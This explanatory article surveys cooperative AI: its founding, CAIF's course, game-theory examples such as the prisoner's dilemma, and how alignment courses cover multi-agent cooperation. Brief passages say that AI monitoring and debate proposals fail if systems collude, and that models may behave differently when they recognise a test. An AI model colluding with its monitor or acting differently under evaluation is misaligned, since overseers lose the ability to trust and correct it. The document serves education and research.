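# How cooperative AI trains its researchers: its foundation, summer schools and game-theory departments, set against alignment courses

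## What cooperative AI is and why it needed its own researchers

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems interact when they act for different people and affect one another's results. Researchers ask how able and how inclined such systems are to cooperate with each other and with humans, and whether AI could help humans cooperate better among themselves. The field got its name in 2020. Since 2021 it has had its own funder and organiser, a UK charity called the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF).

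Cooperative AI developed alongside AI alignment, a larger and better-known field that works on getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Many people who want to make AI safer study alignment first, in reading courses that leave little room for cooperation between systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's own course opens with a lesson called *What is Cooperative AI?*, whose first learning goal is to explain why alignment may not be enough once several systems interact.

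### Where alignment stops

Suppose Alice and Bob each have an AI assistant, and both use the same online service, which slows down for everyone when demand is too high. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this situation with many users, but two are enough to see the problem. Each assistant can limit its use or take as much as it can get. The table gives the value of each outcome, first for Alice and then for Bob.

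| | Bob's assistant holds back | Bob's assistant grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's assistant holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alice's assistant grabs | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now suppose alignment has succeeded completely, and Alice's assistant aims only at a good result for Alice. Grabbing gets her 5 instead of 3 if Bob's assistant holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if Bob's assistant grabs. Grabbing is better either way, so a faithful assistant grabs, and Bob's assistant does the same for Bob. Both users end up with 1 when both could have had 3. Neither can blame their own assistant, because holding back alone would have left its user with 0.

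Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are common ones, and New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* has the same table. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 5 is the temptation payoff, 3 the reward, 1 the punishment and 0 the sucker's payoff. Any four payoffs ranked in this order create the same dilemma.

The two assistants can escape the trap more easily if they expect to meet again. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe the best-known remedy, a rule called grim trigger, under which each assistant holds back until the other grabs once, then grabs for ever. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight of the next round relative to the present one. Holding back for ever is then worth 3/(1 − γ). Grabbing today brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ).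 With the payoffs above, holding back is at least as good whenever γ is ½ or more. Conitzer and Oesterheld still consider this solution brittle. Some games, such as their example of nuclear war, happen only once. Repetition also makes many outcomes stable, including permanent mutual grabbing, so the players still have to settle on the same good one.

Some writers use "alignment" broadly enough that a properly aligned assistant would care about Bob as well. Even then, cooperation can fail, as Conitzer and Oesterheld show with an example in which two agents and humanity want nearly the same thing. Each agent supplies one part of a service, at a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its worse part. Humanity wants that overall quality to be high. Each agent's score is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if it supplies the lower quality, or 2 if they tie. When both choose 7,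 each scores 7 + 2 = 9, but an agent that drops to 6 scores 6 + 4 = 10. From any tie above zero, an agent that steps down by one loses a point of quality and gains two points of bonus. The only equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither agent can improve on by changing alone) is therefore 0 and 0, the worst service possible.

The bonus is as large as 4 on a scale of 7 only to keep the example small. If the agents can choose among finer grades of quality, an arbitrarily small bonus has the same effect, so the problem can arise even when their goals are almost perfectly aligned. The example does require agents that keep pursuing their own scores even as those scores fall, and Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that typical learning algorithms would do this.

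Some of today's language models behave like this and others do not. In one experiment in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of identical agents decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute, with no manager and no communication. Agents running on Claude cooperated 100% of the time, those on DeepSeek 64%, those on Grok 16%, and those on Qwen never. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, another lesson of the course, students read that current models are very accommodating and that such dilemmas have not yet caused conspicuous harm. According to the lesson, there is still reason to worry because there is money in agents that bargain hard and resist exploitation.

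Willis and colleagues simulated something like that pressure. They had three recent small models write 9,216 strategies for three games of this general type, with instructions to be selfish for half of them and to serve the group for the other half. They then simulated 512 users, who could each learn which model and attitude another user had chosen and how well that user had scored, and who tended to copy whoever was doing better. In larger groups, the population drifted towards selfish strategies and poor results for everybody. The agents were anonymous and could not talk to one another, which removes most of the ways people keep each other honest. Willis and colleagues also claim to show only the direction of the pressure and don't forecast when it would take effect. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to settle the matter by training each model to be nice, because users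 may abandon a friendly default once they find that a less friendly one gets them better results.

### Mixed motives and three ways to fail

The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive setting, in which the parties' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. Alice and Bob both prefer 3 each to 1 each, but each would most like to be the only one who grabs. Mixed-motive settings fall between pure common interest, where whatever helps one party helps the others, and pure conflict, as in chess, where cooperation is impossible.

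*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which set out the field's programme, argues that pure conflict is rare. There are 144 distinct games for two players with two options each, counting only how the players rank the four outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Yet the famous successes of multi-agent AI were in chess, go, poker and similar contests. Dafoe and colleagues used a keyword count of citations to check whether research also favoured pure conflict. About 10 to 15% of the references to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. Keywords are a crude measure, and even 15% leaves most citations elsewhere, so the count supports little more than a tilt in attention towards conflict.

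The field also gives less attention to pure common interest because a company that deploys a team of agents on one task will want them to work together and will pay to make that happen. Nobody has quite the same incentive to look after the joint result when the agents belong to rivals or strangers. CAIF makes this argument in its course as part of its case for concentrating on mixed motives.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a CAIF report with more than forty authors, gives the fullest account of what can go wrong. It classifies failures by the agents' objectives and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

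Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two copies of an older language model, GPT-3.5. They trained one on American rules for giving way to an emergency vehicle (pull right) and the other on Indian rules (pull left). The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

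In the report, "conflict" means any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that could have been better for one party without being worse for another. This is broader than the ordinary meaning. It includes war, but also an overfished lake and the result of 1 each that Alice and Bob's assistants produced without any hostility.

Collusion is cooperation that outsiders have good reason not to want. Investigators found that profit margins in duopoly markets rose by 28% when German petrol stations began using price-setting algorithms from 2017. Software can learn that matching a rival's high price pays, even if no one designed it to.

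Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to lessen as AI systems get better at communicating and at modelling each other. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which arise from the agents' goals and may get worse as the agents become more capable. Collusion also matters to alignment research, because several leading proposals for controlling a powerful AI system rely on a second system to monitor it or argue against it, and these proposals fail if the two systems work together. The subject is therefore of some use even to researchers who care only about a developer's control over its own models.

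### The founding

Allan Dafoe and seven colleagues had a first draft of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* in August 2019 and finished it in December 2020 for a workshop on the subject at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Dafoe, the first author, was at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and the other seven worked at DeepMind, the AI laboratory. The group acknowledged that most of the ingredients already existed in game theory, multi-agent systems, economics and political science. They thought researchers in these fields would make more progress if they shared a vocabulary and talked to each other more. They organised the research programme around four things that cooperation needs: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions.

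They also distinguished cooperative AI from alignment. They call alignment a "vertical" problem, in which a machine should do what the human above it intends. Cooperative AI is mostly about "horizontal" problems, which involve several parties whose preferences all count. Its researchers take those preferences as given and ask how the parties can do well together. This division of labour is reasonable, but it has a drawback for teaching, because a course on how to make a machine do what its user wants can cover its whole subject without asking what happens when two such machines meet.

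In May 2021 Dafoe and five co-authors brought the argument to a wider public in *Cooperative AI*, a commentary in the journal *Nature*. In a passage that The Living Library reprinted, they described AI research as "steeped in a kind of methodological individualism" and cited introductory textbooks as evidence. From the start, then, the complaint was partly about what students learn, but they mainly asked for research. The University of Waterloo reported that they wanted more work on cooperative games and social norms, and more contact with fields from psychology to law.

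The same commentary announced CAIF. CAIF's founding notice says the initial commitment of $15 million came from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations. The funder has since been renamed Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*. An early CAIF web page lists five prospective trustees, three of whom had signed the commentary: Dafoe, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Most of the people chosen to oversee the foundation had therefore already argued that its field was neglected. This does not make them wrong, but it is relevant when CAIF describes the need for its own work.

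Training was also part of the Cooperative AI Foundation's plan. Its website lists supporting students, awarding prizes and providing educational tools, alongside ordinary grants, as ways of supporting research. The same page includes a warning that applies to both training and grants: an agent that understands others well can also deceive them, and the ability to make binding promises also allows an agent to make binding threats.

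### From newcomer to researcher

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) explains most fully why the field needs building in its strategy for 2024, which its managing director, David Norman, and research director, Lewis Hammond, published that September. They argue that cooperative AI receives limited attention from universities, the companies developing the most powerful systems, and the governments that will oversee their use. They say only a "tiny fraction" of the world's AI research capacity has gone into interactions between AI systems, but they give no figure, and a foundation has an interest in finding its subject neglected. Hammond and colleagues similarly say that the vast majority of AI safety research concerns a single system, though he is the lead author there too. They explain that making even one advanced system safe is an unsolved problem, and that large groups of interacting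 agents were still uncommon when they wrote. Attention has grown since, and in June 2026 CAIF and partners including Google DeepMind opened a research fund of up to $10 million.

*Cooperative AI three things that confused me as a beginner*, a forum post written by a CAIF employee before the foundation had a curriculum, shows how the neglect affected a newcomer. After almost a year in the job and a well-known general course, AI Safety Fundamentals, the author still struggled to say how cooperative AI differed from alignment. There was very little introductory material. Coming fresh from the course, the author at first thought the capabilities the field wanted to study sounded dangerous. This is one person's account, but someone not already employed in the field might well have given up.

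A newcomer who does persist has several steps to climb before becoming a working researcher. People who organise such training often speak of a talent pipeline, and for this field five steps are useful to keep apart:

1. First contact, when a person finds out that the subject exists and that people work on it.
2. Grounding, which here means enough game theory as well as enough machine learning to follow current papers.
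3. Supervised research, a first project under someone with experience.
4. Funding, such as a grant or a doctoral stipend, that lets the person carry on.
5. A post, at a university, company, nonprofit or public body, where the research is the job.

CAIF and a number of university groups now offer something at most of these steps. It is less clear whether this separate training can replace coverage of cooperative AI in general alignment courses, and the answer may differ by step. A general course has a clear advantage at first contact because it reaches people who weren't looking for cooperative AI, while a specialised school mostly hears from people who already know enough to apply. The specialised school probably has the advantage at the second step, because an hour or two in a general syllabus could cover Alice and Bob's table but hardly the mathematics researchers use to solve the problem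 it shows.

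## What alignment courses teach about cooperation between AI systems

The general course that left a CAIF employee unsure how cooperative AI differs from alignment started in Cambridge. In 2021 a local effective altruism group was running it online as AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of what people can. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, compiled the syllabus. BlueDot Impact, which grew out of the Cambridge group, took over the course and has rewritten it several times. The old syllabi are still online, so anyone can check CAIF's claim that alignment courses neglect cooperation between AI systems.

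The simplest check is to count core readings, the texts that organisers ask every participant to read. A text counts if it is mainly about how several AI systems, or the people and firms behind them, cooperate or fail to cooperate. Reading time is a better measure than the number of titles, so this section uses minutes where organisers published them and titles elsewhere. Neither measure captures what a good facilitator adds in the weekly discussion.

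### Twenty-five minutes in week 7

Ngo's course had seven weeks of required reading, and cooperation came up in the last week, under AI governance. The 2021 edition presented governance both as a field that still needs building and as an attempt to prevent failures of cooperation. The second idea came from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda by Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk. The 2022 edition, *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, assigned sections 1 and 2 of the agenda as core reading and listed the reading time as 25 minutes.

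Clifton worries that very powerful AI systems acting for rival parties could fight, threaten one another or get stuck in dilemmas like Alice and Bob's. The assigned reading covers the introduction and the section on strategy and governance, but not the technical research problems that follow. BlueDot later recorded both assigned sections for its audio series *BlueDot Narrated*.

Ngo also set the exercise of explaining why the ability to make credible commitments matters in Clifton's analysis. The example of Alice and Bob's assistants shows why. A promise to hold back changes nothing by itself, because either assistant can still get its user 5 instead of 3 by breaking it while the other keeps it. Now suppose they can sign a binding contract that imposes a penalty of p on anyone who grabs. If the other side holds back, grabbing brings 5 − p, against 3 for holding back. If the other side grabs,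 it brings 1 − p, against 0. If p is more than 2, holding back is better in both cases, so both users get 3 and neither side incurs the penalty.

Commitment can also be used for extortion. Suppose only Alice's assistant can bind itself, and it commits to grab unless Bob hands over part of his 3. If Bob refuses, he can get at most 1, so he does better to hand over any amount less than 2, and Alice can end up with nearly 5. A participant who worked through both cases would have learned something central to the field. But Ngo asked participants to choose one of the week's three exercises, and the other two were about different subjects.

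The core readings for the seven weeks take 75, 90, 100, 70, 110, 95 and either 105 or 110 minutes, depending on which of three short posts a participant picked in week 7. The total is 645 or 650 minutes, so Clifton's share is 3.9 or 3.8%. This total excludes one full paper in week 4, for which Ngo gave no time, and an optional introduction to machine learning. Including the introduction would lower the share to 3.2%.

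These 25 minutes were only part of Week 7, which also covered careers and agent foundations, mathematical work on what it means for a system to reason and act in a world it is part of. None of the week's six discussion prompts was about failures of cooperation, so a group could easily have spent its hour and a half together without mentioning Clifton.

Participants could also read two optional texts by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley. *What multipolar failure looks like*, a 45-minute read, describes a world in which companies hand more and more decisions to AI systems because their competitors do. The economy drifts away from human needs, even though no person or AI system set out to harm anyone.

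The other text, a 40-minute read, is about programs that can read each other's code. If two programs both follow the rule "cooperate if I can prove that the other will cooperate", they will cooperate, even though each seems to have to wait for the other. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, by which a formal system that can prove the statement "if this claim is provable, then it is true" can also prove the claim itself. Take the claim that both programs cooperate. If it is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the claim true. By Löb's theorem, the claim is provable, so both programs cooperate. Critch showed that a version of this works for programs with limited time to search for proofs.

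Together the two texts take 85 minutes to read, more than three times as long as the core reading on the subject. So Ngo knew this literature and pointed people to it, but didn't require much of it.

Ngo explained cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in the main text of week 4 in 2021, then moved it to the end of that week's further reading in 2022. In this method, a person and an AI system share a goal that only the person knows, which gives the person a reason to teach and the system a reason to watch. Ngo noted in 2022 that the case for using it on tasks humans can't evaluate depends on implausibly accurate models of human irrationality. The move reduced the course's coverage of cooperative AI less than the method's name suggests, because one person and one machine with a shared goal have no conflict of interest to settle.

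The other is debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. It had 50 minutes of core reading in 2022, twice as much as Clifton. Counting it would raise the total to nearly 12%. But debate is a way of supervising AI systems, and the debaters aren't supposed to cooperate, so most of what alignment students read about interactions between AI systems was about adversarial ones.

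### How the reading disappeared

Sources for 2023 differ on whether Clifton's agenda was optional reading. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7*, the governance unit of that year's edition, lists it first among ten optional resources, not among the six main ones. Allan Dafoe's overview of AI governance, which had appeared next to it in the core list the year before, remained a main resource. But in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, Mitchell Reynolds, a paid facilitator in both years, writes that groups could replace the governance week with one on agent foundations. Clifton's agenda is among the seven readings Reynolds lists for that week, and it isn't marked as optional, although Reynolds marks optional readings elsewhere.

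Both records could be right if BlueDot rearranged the material after the first groups had taken the course. In that case, whether someone read Clifton in early 2023 depended on a choice their group made for other reasons. Reynolds preferred the governance week, but his group chose agent foundations. If the reading still took 25 minutes, it made up about 4% of the total for groups like his and none of it for the others.

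A topic's position in the course also affected how many participants it reached. Adam Jones of BlueDot estimates in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (2024) that 44% of participants in the March 2023 course attended the final session of the reading phase. Some people surely read without attending, and others attended without reading, but a subject that organisers put in the last week probably failed to reach about half of those who enrolled.

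A text loses still more readers when it moves to the optional list. Jones found that further resources on the March 2024 course rarely had more than 20 readers each. He left out texts that had once been core, because they distort the figure, so Clifton's agenda may have had slightly more readers than that in 2023. He also notes that people may not bother to tick off what they read voluntarily. Even with both qualifications, the figures don't suggest that most participants know the optional texts.

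By 2024 the governance unit no longer included the agenda. The revised *Unit 7* on BlueDot's site has five main resources and twelve optional ones, on subjects such as computing power, watermarking and tests for dangerous abilities, but nothing by Clifton. *Unit 2*, which covers what alignment is, has nothing by Clifton or Critch. BlueDot ran no alignment course between March 2023 and March 2024, according to its *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024), and the syllabus had changed a great deal by the time the course resumed. BlueDot most likely dropped the reading during that rewrite.

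An entry of about 130 words on "cooperative AI safety research" took its place. It appears in both the June and October 2024 versions of a list of what the course had left out, which was one of the six main resources in the last reading unit, *Unit 8*. BlueDot explains there that most of the course concerned individual systems, that different people already use many systems at once, and that these sometimes interact badly or escalate conflicts. The entry at least gave participants who reached the final week the name of the field, which is what a newcomer needs first.

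### A return in the first unit

BlueDot has since replaced the alignment course with one on technical AI safety, which takes about 30 hours over six days or six weeks. In early 2026, one of the six main resources in its first unit was *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the CAIF report by Hammond and colleagues, so cooperation between AI systems was back in the required reading.

The six resources together take 1 hour 50 minutes, so BlueDot can hardly expect anyone to read all of a long report. If the time is split evenly, the report gets about 18 minutes. The course outline adds roughly 14 hours of reading and exercises in units 2 to 6, so the report would be about 2% of the listed work. This rough estimate isn't quite comparable with the 4% for 2022, because the total now includes exercises.

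In 18 minutes a participant could take in the three kinds of failure (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and perhaps the seven risk factors that Hammond and colleagues list alongside them, but couldn't learn to analyse any of them. The risk factors are information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment problems (the subject of Ngo's old exercise), emergent agency and multi-agent security.

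The reading's new place in the first unit may matter more than its length. People drop out as a course goes on, so a text in the first unit reaches almost everyone who starts. It also reaches them before they have settled on what to work on. A shorter reading in unit 1 could well introduce more people to cooperative AI than Clifton's 25-minute reading did in week 7.

After that the course returns to individual systems and covers how to train them, test them, look inside them and limit the damage they do. The later topic closest to cooperation between AI systems is probably gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI takes over their economic and political roles, without any one system seizing power. The main resources of *Unit 5* include a summary of it. Gradual disempowerment involves many systems, but the topic is about what happens to humans, not how the systems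 deal with one another.

Most people don't begin with this course. BlueDot tells newcomers to start with *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course whose description doesn't mention cooperation between AI systems. Participants can study threats such as concentration of power, gradual disempowerment, pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. Some then go on to the technical course.

These choices reach beyond the roughly 12,000 people BlueDot has trained. In *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, Joshua Landes of BlueDot invites student societies, workplaces and groups of friends to use the reading lists to run their own courses without asking permission. Landes names four courses that BlueDot runs itself, on AGI strategy, technical AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Clifton's agenda is also on BlueDot's site, but in a unit of the separate cooperative AI course that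 CAIF developed.

### Student groups and a textbook

MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group, runs a reading course in which participants do all the work during the weekly meetings. Seven of its topics run from an introduction to machine learning through outer and inner alignment to interpretability and evaluations. None is about cooperation between AI systems. Debate appears again, under control and oversight, and gradual disempowerment is one of the threat models. The reading list includes work from 2026, so the omission is not due to an old syllabus.

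By contrast, the textbook from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, has a chapter on collective action problems, one of eight in the book. The textbook is *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* by Dan Hendrycks. *Collective action and multi-agent dynamics*, Clawdemy's study notes on that chapter, focuses on the kind of trap that caught Alice and Bob's assistants. One example in the notes is a race in which every developer invests too little in safety. The center also runs a course based on the book, which ends with four weeks for projects. One of the two best projects of summer 2025 was a method for detecting attacks on multi-agent systems.

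This course gives the subject one of its eight chapters, far more than BlueDot has ever given it, and includes game theory that wouldn't fit in 18 minutes. General courses can therefore make room for the subject. The emphasis differs from CAIF's, though, because a race between developers is a problem among companies run by people, and someone could understand it fully without asking how two AI agents should bargain.

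| Course or book | Required reading on cooperation between AI systems | Share of the whole | Optional reading on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, 2022 | Clifton, sections 1 and 2 (25 minutes, week 7) | 3.8–3.9% | Two texts by Critch (85 minutes) |
| AI Alignment 2023, governance week | None | 0% | Clifton |
| AI Alignment 2023, agent foundations week, as Reynolds lists it | Clifton | About 4% | None |
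| AI Alignment 2024 | About 130 words in a list of omitted topics | Under 1% | None in the alignment and governance units |
| Technical AI Safety, early 2026 | Hammond and colleagues (one of six texts in unit 1) | About 2%, estimated | None in unit 1 |
| MIT AI Alignment, 2026 | None in the seven topics above | 0 of 7 topics | None in the seven topics above |
| Center for AI Safety textbook | A chapter on collective action problems | 1 of 8 chapters | Not applicable |

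Neither Ngo nor BlueDot ever gave cooperative AI its own unit in an alignment course. Even in *Alignment 201 curriculum*, the more advanced course that Ngo compiled as a sequel, none of the five weeks that everyone took was about cooperation. People in the field sometimes speak as if alignment courses had dropped the subject, but they dropped only one reading on it.

Agent foundations had its own track in the sequel and a full unit in BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)*, but organisers dropped it from the 2024 unit list. That year it appeared alongside cooperative AI among the topics the course didn't cover. Advocates of agent foundations could ask BlueDot to restore a unit that facilitators had already taught, while advocates of cooperative AI would have to write one and then persuade BlueDot to make room for it.

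### Why organisers leave it out

The only reason BlueDot gives for leaving out cooperation is time. At the top of its list of omitted topics, it tells participants that an eight-week part-time course can't cover everything about alignment. That explains why BlueDot had to omit some topics, but not why cooperation was one of them.

In June 2024, BlueDot lengthened the reading phase from seven sessions to eight. It used the extra session to cover making models robust against people who try to trick them, making them unlearn dangerous knowledge, and controlling models that might be working against their users. BlueDot explained that control had fit poorly in the governance week, and that the other two were active areas of research in which participants had expressed interest. Cooperative AI was also an active area, but participants were less likely to express interest in it because people seldom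 ask for a subject they haven't been shown.

The 2024 unit on alignment has twenty optional resources. Two are on digital minds and digital people, but none are on how AI systems might cooperate. A lack of time can't explain this omission, since another optional resource wouldn't add to the required work.

Employers' needs probably partly explain what these courses teach. BlueDot says it runs a talent pipeline, and its page for *Technical AI Safety* tells applicants that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety teams working on interpretability, evaluations and alignment. It promises the fluency those jobs require. ARENA, another well-known programme, is narrower still. The course directory *Self study* describes it as machine-learning engineering training for people who want technical roles in alignment. If organisers judge a course by the jobs its graduates get, they will teach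 the skills employers are hiring for.

Choosing course topics by where the jobs are is fair to participants, who need work, but it is a circular way to judge which topics matter. A neglected field has few jobs to offer, and it will stay neglected if courses follow the jobs. The research fund that CAIF and its partners opened in June 2026 may weaken this cycle a little, but a research grant is a less secure prospect than a job at a large company.

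Many alignment researchers would give a more principled reason for solving the problem of a single misaligned system first. If one system could take over the world, people who can't align it won't get to work on how several systems bargain. Ngo gave participants the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of alignment, in which one AI tries to do what one operator wants. He asked in a discussion prompt what alignment with a group would mean, but the course was built around the simpler case.

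Work on cooperation adds nothing if highly capable AI systems would avoid conflict simply because it is costly, or if making each system do what its user wants would be enough to prevent costly conflict. The example of Alice and Bob's assistants suggests that the second is false, at least in simple cases. The first is more open. Better reasoning might help agents find deals that both prefer, but it doesn't remove the advantage of being able to make a believable threat.

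A milder version of the same view is that developers might make language models cooperative with the methods they already use to make them helpful, by training on human judgements of good and bad behaviour. Alignment courses teach those methods at length. Their graduates would then have the tools to train for good behaviour in a mixed-motive setting but lack the game theory to define it, and the game theory may be easier to learn later.

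Another possible defence, that universities already teach game theory and a short course should cover what students can't get elsewhere, works for an economics graduate but less well for BlueDot's audience. Its technical course is aimed at engineers and at researchers in machine learning, computer science and mathematics, many of whom have never taken a course in game theory. Those who have will know the prisoner's dilemma, but probably not what changes when the players are programs that can read each other's code. Leaving each discipline to teach its own part also preserves the fragmentation that Dafoe and colleagues founded the field to overcome.

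In November 2020, before most of these courses existed, Critch made a broader case against the usual priorities in his essay *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety*. He scored about ten research areas on how much they would help humanity survive advanced AI, how much a researcher would learn by working in them, and how neglected they were. He also sorted them by how many people and how many AI systems they involved.

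Critch gave low marks to preference learning, which aims to get one system to do what one person wants. Companies can't sell a product that ignores its users, so he expected them to pay for this work whatever safety researchers did. He gave much higher marks to areas that deal with many parties at once. These included computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into a single decision, and accountability, which covers ways of finding out who is responsible for what an AI system does. Nobody in particular profits from solving these problems, so an additional researcher would make the most difference there.

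Critch's scores don't quite support criticizing every syllabus in the table, since he also rated interpretability highly and BlueDot has taught it in every edition. He gave a low score for usefulness to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the technical area closest to cooperative AI at the time, and expected it to have plenty of researchers by 2030. Agents that get better at dealing with one another don't automatically become better for people. His ranking therefore supports teaching about institutions and conflicting interests, and only partly supports teaching the game theory of AI agents.

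The scores were also one researcher's judgement, and much of the ranking depends on the prediction that companies would solve the single-system problem because doing so is profitable. Someone who thinks commercial pressure will produce systems that only look aligned has little reason to spend less time on alignment, even if they agree with Critch about everything else.

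## The online course Introduction to Cooperative AI

CAIF wrote its first online curriculum in 2024, when newcomers to the field had almost nothing introductory to read. It offered the curriculum on its *Cooperative AI Events* page to people preparing for that June's summer school. By September, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Cooperative AI Course* (2024), the course had a page on AI Safety Fundamentals, the website where BlueDot ran its alignment course. BlueDot presented *Introduction to Cooperative AI* there as a separate course "provided by" CAIF, free to anyone.

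In late 2024, a student taking BlueDot's alignment course could have found a whole course on cooperative AI on the same website. But the alignment course didn't require anyone to open it, and devoted only 130 words to cooperative AI, in the last reading unit, which many participants never reached. The claim that cooperative AI had to train its researchers outside the alignment courses is therefore only partly right.

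CAIF has since moved the material to its own website, where anyone can study it alone, and also runs it as a facilitated course. The latest run lasted eight weeks, from 6 July to 28 August 2026. According to CAIF's course page, participants needed 4.5 to 5.5 hours a week, including a 90-minute discussion led by someone who works in the field. By CAIF's estimates, the required reading and exercises add up to 27 hours 20 minutes, and the discussions another 12 hours. Ngo's 2022 alignment course had less than 11 hours of timed core reading, of which 25 minutes were about cooperation.

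### From five main units to eight

BlueDot Impact lists eight units for the older version too, but the first three were optional background. The table shows where each subject went.

| Subject | Older version | Present version | Required time now |
|---|---|---|---|
| What cooperative AI is | Unit 4 | Unit 1 | 1 h 35 min |
| Mixed-motive settings | No unit of its own | Unit 2 | 2 h |
| Large and complex systems | No unit of its own | Unit 3 | 3 h 45 min |
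| Cooperative agents | Unit 5 | Unit 4 | 4 h 30 min |
| Norms and institutions | Unit 7 | Unit 5 | 4 h 30 min |
| AI for human cooperation | Unit 8 | Unit 6 | 3 h 30 min |
| Backfire risks | Unit 6, as "differential progress" | Unit 7 | 3 h 15 min |
| Choosing what to work on | No unit of its own | Unit 8 | 4 h 15 min |
| Game theory and machine learning | Units 1 and 2, optional | Appendix | None |
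| AI safety, ethics and governance | Unit 3, optional | No unit | None |

The units on complex systems and prioritisation are new. The unit on backfire risks covers the chance that work meant to improve cooperation also helps agents to collude, deceive or coerce. It has a clearer title and more time than the older unit, BlueDot Impact's *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, and still requires three of that unit's five main readings.

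The Cooperative AI Foundation also dropped the background session on AI safety, and its *Appendix* covers only game theory and machine learning. The foundation now asks applicants for "some experience in beneficial AI". Many applicants presumably got it from courses like BlueDot's, so the separate course still depends to some extent on the alignment courses.

The first two units explain the case for cooperative AI, including the limits of alignment and the difference between mixed and shared motives. In one exercise, learners read how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office. They look for behaviour that doesn't fit the setting, then consider how the model would act if Anthropic retrained it to run the shop better. The Cooperative AI Foundation uses the exercise to show why a friendly model may not stay friendly when someone has money at stake.

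Unit 3, *Large and Complex Systems of Agents*, covers situations too large for a payoff table. CAIF suggests game theory for a few agents with a lot at stake, and the science of complex systems for huge numbers of interactions that may each matter very little. Learners take a disaster such as the 2010 flash crash, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and propose three safeguards that could have limited the damage. They also spend 80 minutes on four of the risk factors in the report by Hammond and colleagues. Units 2, 7 and 8 assign other parts of that report, for a total of 157 minutes. BlueDot's technical course allots about 18 minutes to the whole report.

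### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

A short video in unit 1 introduces the distinction between cooperative capabilities and dispositions. A capability is something an agent can do, such as predicting another agent's move or making a binding promise. A disposition, or propensity, is something it tends to do. For example, an assistant may be able to keep a promise but still break it whenever it would benefit from doing so.

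A stronger disposition isn't always better, either. CAIF's guide for grant applicants, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, gives the example of punitiveness, which can support cooperation in one context and lead to conflict in another.

BlueDot Impact's older unit on this subject, *Cooperative Intelligence*, included readings on two capabilities, learning to communicate and modeling other agents. In the present version, *Cooperative Agents*, learners first write their own definition of a cooperative agent, then spend an hour on a list of properties drawn up by Cecilia Tilli of CAIF, and later rewrite their definition. CAIF warns them that a definition must describe an agent people would choose to use. Most people would rather have an assistant that gets them a good deal than one that always puts the common good first.

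Another exercise applies this to inequity aversion, a trained dislike of unequal results. CAIF asks why a company wouldn't give its agents this trait without outside pressure or an agreement with its competitors. Much as with Alice and Bob, everyone might do better if all agents had the trait, but the first company to add it may give its customers an agent that others can exploit.

Separating capabilities from dispositions also affects how researchers test models. An agent that takes more than its share in a simulated dilemma may lack the capability to see the benefit of restraint, or the disposition to act on it. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* (2026) argues that toy experiments with current models can't provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in real settings. CAIF's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* adds that models sometimes behave differently when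 they recognise a test, and a textbook dilemma is easy to recognise. CAIF still uses toy games heavily because they teach the logic of cooperation well, but learners shouldn't treat a model's score in one as a forecast of behaviour in real settings.

### Why repetition makes cooperation possible

Grim trigger, the rule of holding back until the other side grabs and then grabbing for ever, kept Alice and Bob's assistants cooperating as long as the discount factor γ, the weight of the next round, was at least ½. In any prisoner's dilemma, comparing the one-off gain from grabbing with the loss in every later round gives the condition γ ≥ (temptation − reward)/(temptation − punishment), here (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. γ can also stand for the chance of another round, and at ½ the assistants meet twice on average. The threat to grab for ever is believable because, once both are grabbing, neither gains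 by holding back alone. But both must be unsure when the game will end. If they know which round is the last, they have nothing to lose by grabbing in it, so they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first.

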